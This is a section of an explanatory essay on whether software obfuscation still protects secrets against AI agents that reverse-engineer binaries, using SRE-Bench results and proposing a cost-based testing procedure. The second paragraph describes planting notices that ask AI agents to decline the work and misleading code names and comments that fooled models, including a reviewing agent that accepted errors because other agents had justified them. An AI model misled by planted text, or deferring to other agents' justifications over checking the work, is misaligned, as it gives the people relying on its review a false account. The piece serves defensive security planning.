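### The case for obfuscation

Popular AI (2026), in *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries*, argues that obfuscated and server-dependent programs remain much harder to analyze. This is true for most models on SRE-Bench. Stronger protection lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's average from 3.19, when the program decrypted itself all at once, to 1.93, when it decrypted pages only as needed and kept checking for observers. GPT-6 Astra showed no such pattern, and its lowest average, 5.25, was on the simplest protection. Commercial protectors might do better than this experimental one, but SRE-Bench did not test them.

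Developers can also aim obfuscation at the language model itself. Spence and colleagues added notices asking AI agents to decline the work. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 quickly recognized the notices as irrelevant, and in one setup a notice helped the agent find the protected code. Misleading text seems more promising. Guzmán Lorenzo found that a model copied false names from obfuscated code, and in Heumann's project the reviewing agent accepted mistakes because other agents had written comments justifying them. But an agent that tests the program's behavior can catch many of the resulting errors, so misleading text may make the analysis more work without hiding much.

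Servers offer better protection, provided that the secret stays there. In four of SRE-Bench's eight protection schemes, a server supplied the decryption key, and GPT-6 Astra still averaged between 5.56 and 6.00. The key must reach the user's machine each time the program runs, so someone with permission to run it may be able to capture the key from memory. If the server does the secret calculation itself, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Even then, queries can reveal a simple secret, and a single call revealed the constant in `motion`. The company also has to keep the server running, and users have to be online.

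A fourth argument is that automated tools can produce new variants faster than analysts can study them. SRE-Bench's protection changes its instruction encodings with each build, so what an analyst learns about one build may not apply to the next. This helps malware authors more than software companies. Malware authors can release many variants with little effort, and defenders may need a new analysis for each one they fail to connect with the others. A company selling one popular program gives every attacker the same target for as long as that version is in use, and one successful attacker can share the result.

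### Deciding what to rely on

A company can decide how far to rely on obfuscation by treating it as a delay and measuring that delay:

1. Define the secret, who might want it and how long it has to last. "The pricing algorithm, from competitors, until the next release" is specific enough to test.
2. Move whatever can run on a server off the user's machine, starting with keys that would expose every customer. Fix known flaws instead of hiding them. Spence and colleagues note that 46.5% of the flaws in the US government's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities come from vendors that don't release source code.
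3. Build the program with and without protection, and have the strongest available agent try to recover the secret from both. Give it a decompiler, a debugger and several attempts. Count refusals separately, because an attacker may have a model that doesn't refuse. A human expert should try as well, with the agent's help.
4. Estimate the cost of a success as the cost of one attempt, including checking the result, divided by the success rate. If an attempt costs $40, checking it costs $60 and one in four succeeds, a success costs (40 + 60) / 0.25 = $400. If the same calculation gives $100 for the unprotected build, the protection has added only $300.
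5. Compare the cost with what the secret is worth to an attacker, and leave a wide margin for better models. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the cost per solved task on protected programs fell by a factor of seven. Another fall of that size would turn a $20,000 barrier into one of less than $3,000. A single pair of models doesn't establish a trend, but it is reason enough to repeat the test after every major model release.
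6. Plan for the protection to fail. Keys should be replaceable, and breaking one release should not make the next one easier to break.

For common kinds of secret, this leads to the following expectations:

| Secret | What obfuscation can be relied on for |
|---|---|
| A key that unlocks every customer's data | Nothing; keep it on a server |
| A flaw that the company hasn't fixed | Nothing; fix it |
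| An algorithm that must run on the user's machine | A delay, to be measured again with each new generation of models |
| A license check that changes with every release | Possibly protection until the next release, if tests support it |
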